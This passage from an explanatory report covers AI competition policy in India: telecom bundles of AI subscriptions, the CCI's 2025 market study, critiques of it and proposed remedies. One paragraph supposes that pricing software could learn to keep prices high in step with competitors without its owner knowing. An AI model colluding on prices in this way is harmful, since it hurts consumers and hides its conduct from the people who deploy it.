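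Such a network could make switching easier, which would address the complaint about cloud credits. It is less clear whether the network could supply the computing power to train a large model, which needs thousands of chips working closely together. The round table's doubt about late entrants also applies here.

The project belongs to a fellowship that the European AI & Society Fund, a funder of work on AI and the public interest, began in November 2024 with eight teams, 14 people and support from the Open Society Foundations. In its call for applicants, *Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power* (2024), the fund asked for research into "so-called partnerships" in the AI supply chain, so it was not neutral about them. The fund's *AI & Market Power* summarises the teams' joint findings that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud layer, dominate the distribution of models and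 shape startups through investment. The fund also warns that "sovereign AI" programmes, by which governments try to build national AI capacity, may channel public money to these companies. The summary gives no separate result for Suri's team, so one can't treat these conclusions as hers.

*How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition*, a column Suri wrote with Kathuria for the Business Standard, is better evidence of her own views. It is about a deal between Airtel, India's second-largest telecom company, and Perplexity, an AI search company. The column probably dates from August 2025, since they mention a parliamentary report from that month as new. Suri's byline is "lawyer and researcher" and includes the fellowship but not CIS. She may have left CIS by then, or may have been writing only for herself, as the column includes a note that its views are personal.

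Airtel offered its 390 million users a free year of Perplexity's premium service. Suri and Kathuria call this a zero-cost bundle, meaning the customer pays nothing extra. People tend to stay with the service they already have, so a telecom company can help decide which AI company wins. Suri and Kathuria compare the offer with Microsoft's bundling of Media Player with Windows, which the European Commission ruled against in 2004, and with Facebook's Free Basics, which gave Indians free access to a limited set of websites until the telecom regulator banned it. They want regulators to demand full transparency about such partnerships and assess each one on its merits.

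That request is modest and easy to support, but the comparisons are looser. Free Basics made some websites cheaper to visit than others, whereas an Airtel customer could still open a rival chatbot on the same terms as before. Suri and Kathuria also cite the CCI's case over Google's apps on Android televisions, but this ended in a settlement of about ₹20 crore. AZB describe a later complaint about Microsoft's preinstalled antivirus, Defender, which the CCI dismissed because users were free to install another. By that reasoning, an optional subscription would be hard to challenge.

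The test from the 2024 explainer doesn't help much either. A free year is surely below cost, but neither company looks dominant, since Airtel had about 34% of the telecom market and Perplexity was a newcomer. Suri and Kathuria reply that Perplexity is hardly an underdog, because it depends on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and has funding from Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. But relying on several competing suppliers makes a company much less dependent than relying on one, and Bezos's investment doesn't give Amazon control of Perplexity.

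Other companies soon made similar offers. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026), OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of its ChatGPT Go subscription on 4 November 2025, and customers of Jio, Airtel's rival, could get Google's Gemini Pro free. So Airtel's deal didn't shut out other AI companies, at least in the first year. The period now beginning will be a better test. ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399 a month unless the customer cancels, and the number who pay, switch or leave will show how strongly customers tend to stay with the service they have. The free offers may have hurt small Indian AI companies most, because they can't give their products away for a year.

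### The CCI's study of AI

The CCI published its own study of AI and competition on 6 October 2025. The Management Development Institute carried it out, and later also carried out the study of the draft bill's thresholds. The figures support much of what Nayyar and Suri had argued. Nvidia had 88% of the Indian market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had nearly 65% of the market for computing power. Nayyar reported from the study that about two thirds of Indian AI startups were building applications and only 3% were developing foundation models. This is stronger evidence than the *Shark Tank* sample, and it fits the remark at the round table that Indian money goes to apps.

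The CCI saw many of the same dangers. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Commission released market study report* lists exclusive partnerships and lock-in among them, along with collusion by algorithm and price discrimination. But the CCI differed from Nayyar and Suri on what to do. It urged companies to audit their own AI systems and be more open about them, according to the government's press release on TaxGuru. The study also proposed improving the CCI's technical capacity and creating a think tank on digital markets, according to Rediff's *CCI Market Study*. The CIS researchers had likewise asked for technical staff in 2024.

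A self-audit suits some of these problems better than others. A shop that buys pricing software may not know that the software has learned to keep prices high in step with competitors, and an audit could reveal this. An audit is less useful when a cloud provider demands exclusivity from a startup, because the provider already knows it is doing so.

Nayyar, who by then worked at IT for Change in Bengaluru, criticised the study in April 2026 and at greater length in The India Forum in May. He thanks Suri for feedback on both articles, but the argument is his. He objects that the CCI mixed up problems within the AI industry with problems that arise when other businesses use AI, and treated competition and innovation as the same thing. A shortage of skilled engineers, for example, holds startups back but has little to do with anyone's market power. He adds that the CCI judged innovation by market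 size and customer adoption, with little attention to drawbacks such as energy use or effects on workers. His main complaint is that the CCI would keep to ex-post enforcement.

He is right about the mismatch between the CCI's diagnosis and its remedies, and a recent ruling supports his case. In March 2025, the appeal tribunal upheld the finding against Google but struck down several of the CCI's orders about future conduct and cut the fine by about three quarters. According to AZB, the tribunal held that the CCI had prematurely treated Google as a "gatekeeper", and that existing law requires proof of a violation first. The CCI therefore can't simply impose ex-ante duties on AI companies under the law it has.

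Nayyar's remedy, reviving the draft Digital Competition Bill, fits the evidence less well. The draft covers cloud services but not chips or AI models, so it would leave out Nvidia, the most dominant company in the CCI's figures. It also has no rules on mergers or partnerships. Parliament would have to extend the bill considerably to cover the AI supply chain he describes. According to AZB, an August 2025 report on the CCI's role suggested one such extension, adding virtual assistants, as the CIS researchers had asked.

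As a smaller first step, the consumer group CUTS International wants India to ask cloud companies to extend the voluntary commitments they made to the British regulator, such as waiving the fees they charge customers for moving data out, according to The Pioneer. If the companies agree, this would ease the lock-in from cloud credits without a new law. CUTS thanks Suri among the experts it consulted for its cloud research, but she may not share its preference for existing law.

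AZB describe the CCI's approach in 2026 as "wait-and-see", because it monitors acquisitions and partnerships in AI but has taken no enforcement action. Surabhi reported that in July it was considering a wider market study of the digital economy. Its chairperson, Ravneet Kaur, warned in September that AI could intensify discriminatory pricing, market manipulation and companies' favouring of their own products, according to Rediff's *CCI Chairperson Flags AI Risks In Digital Markets* (2026).
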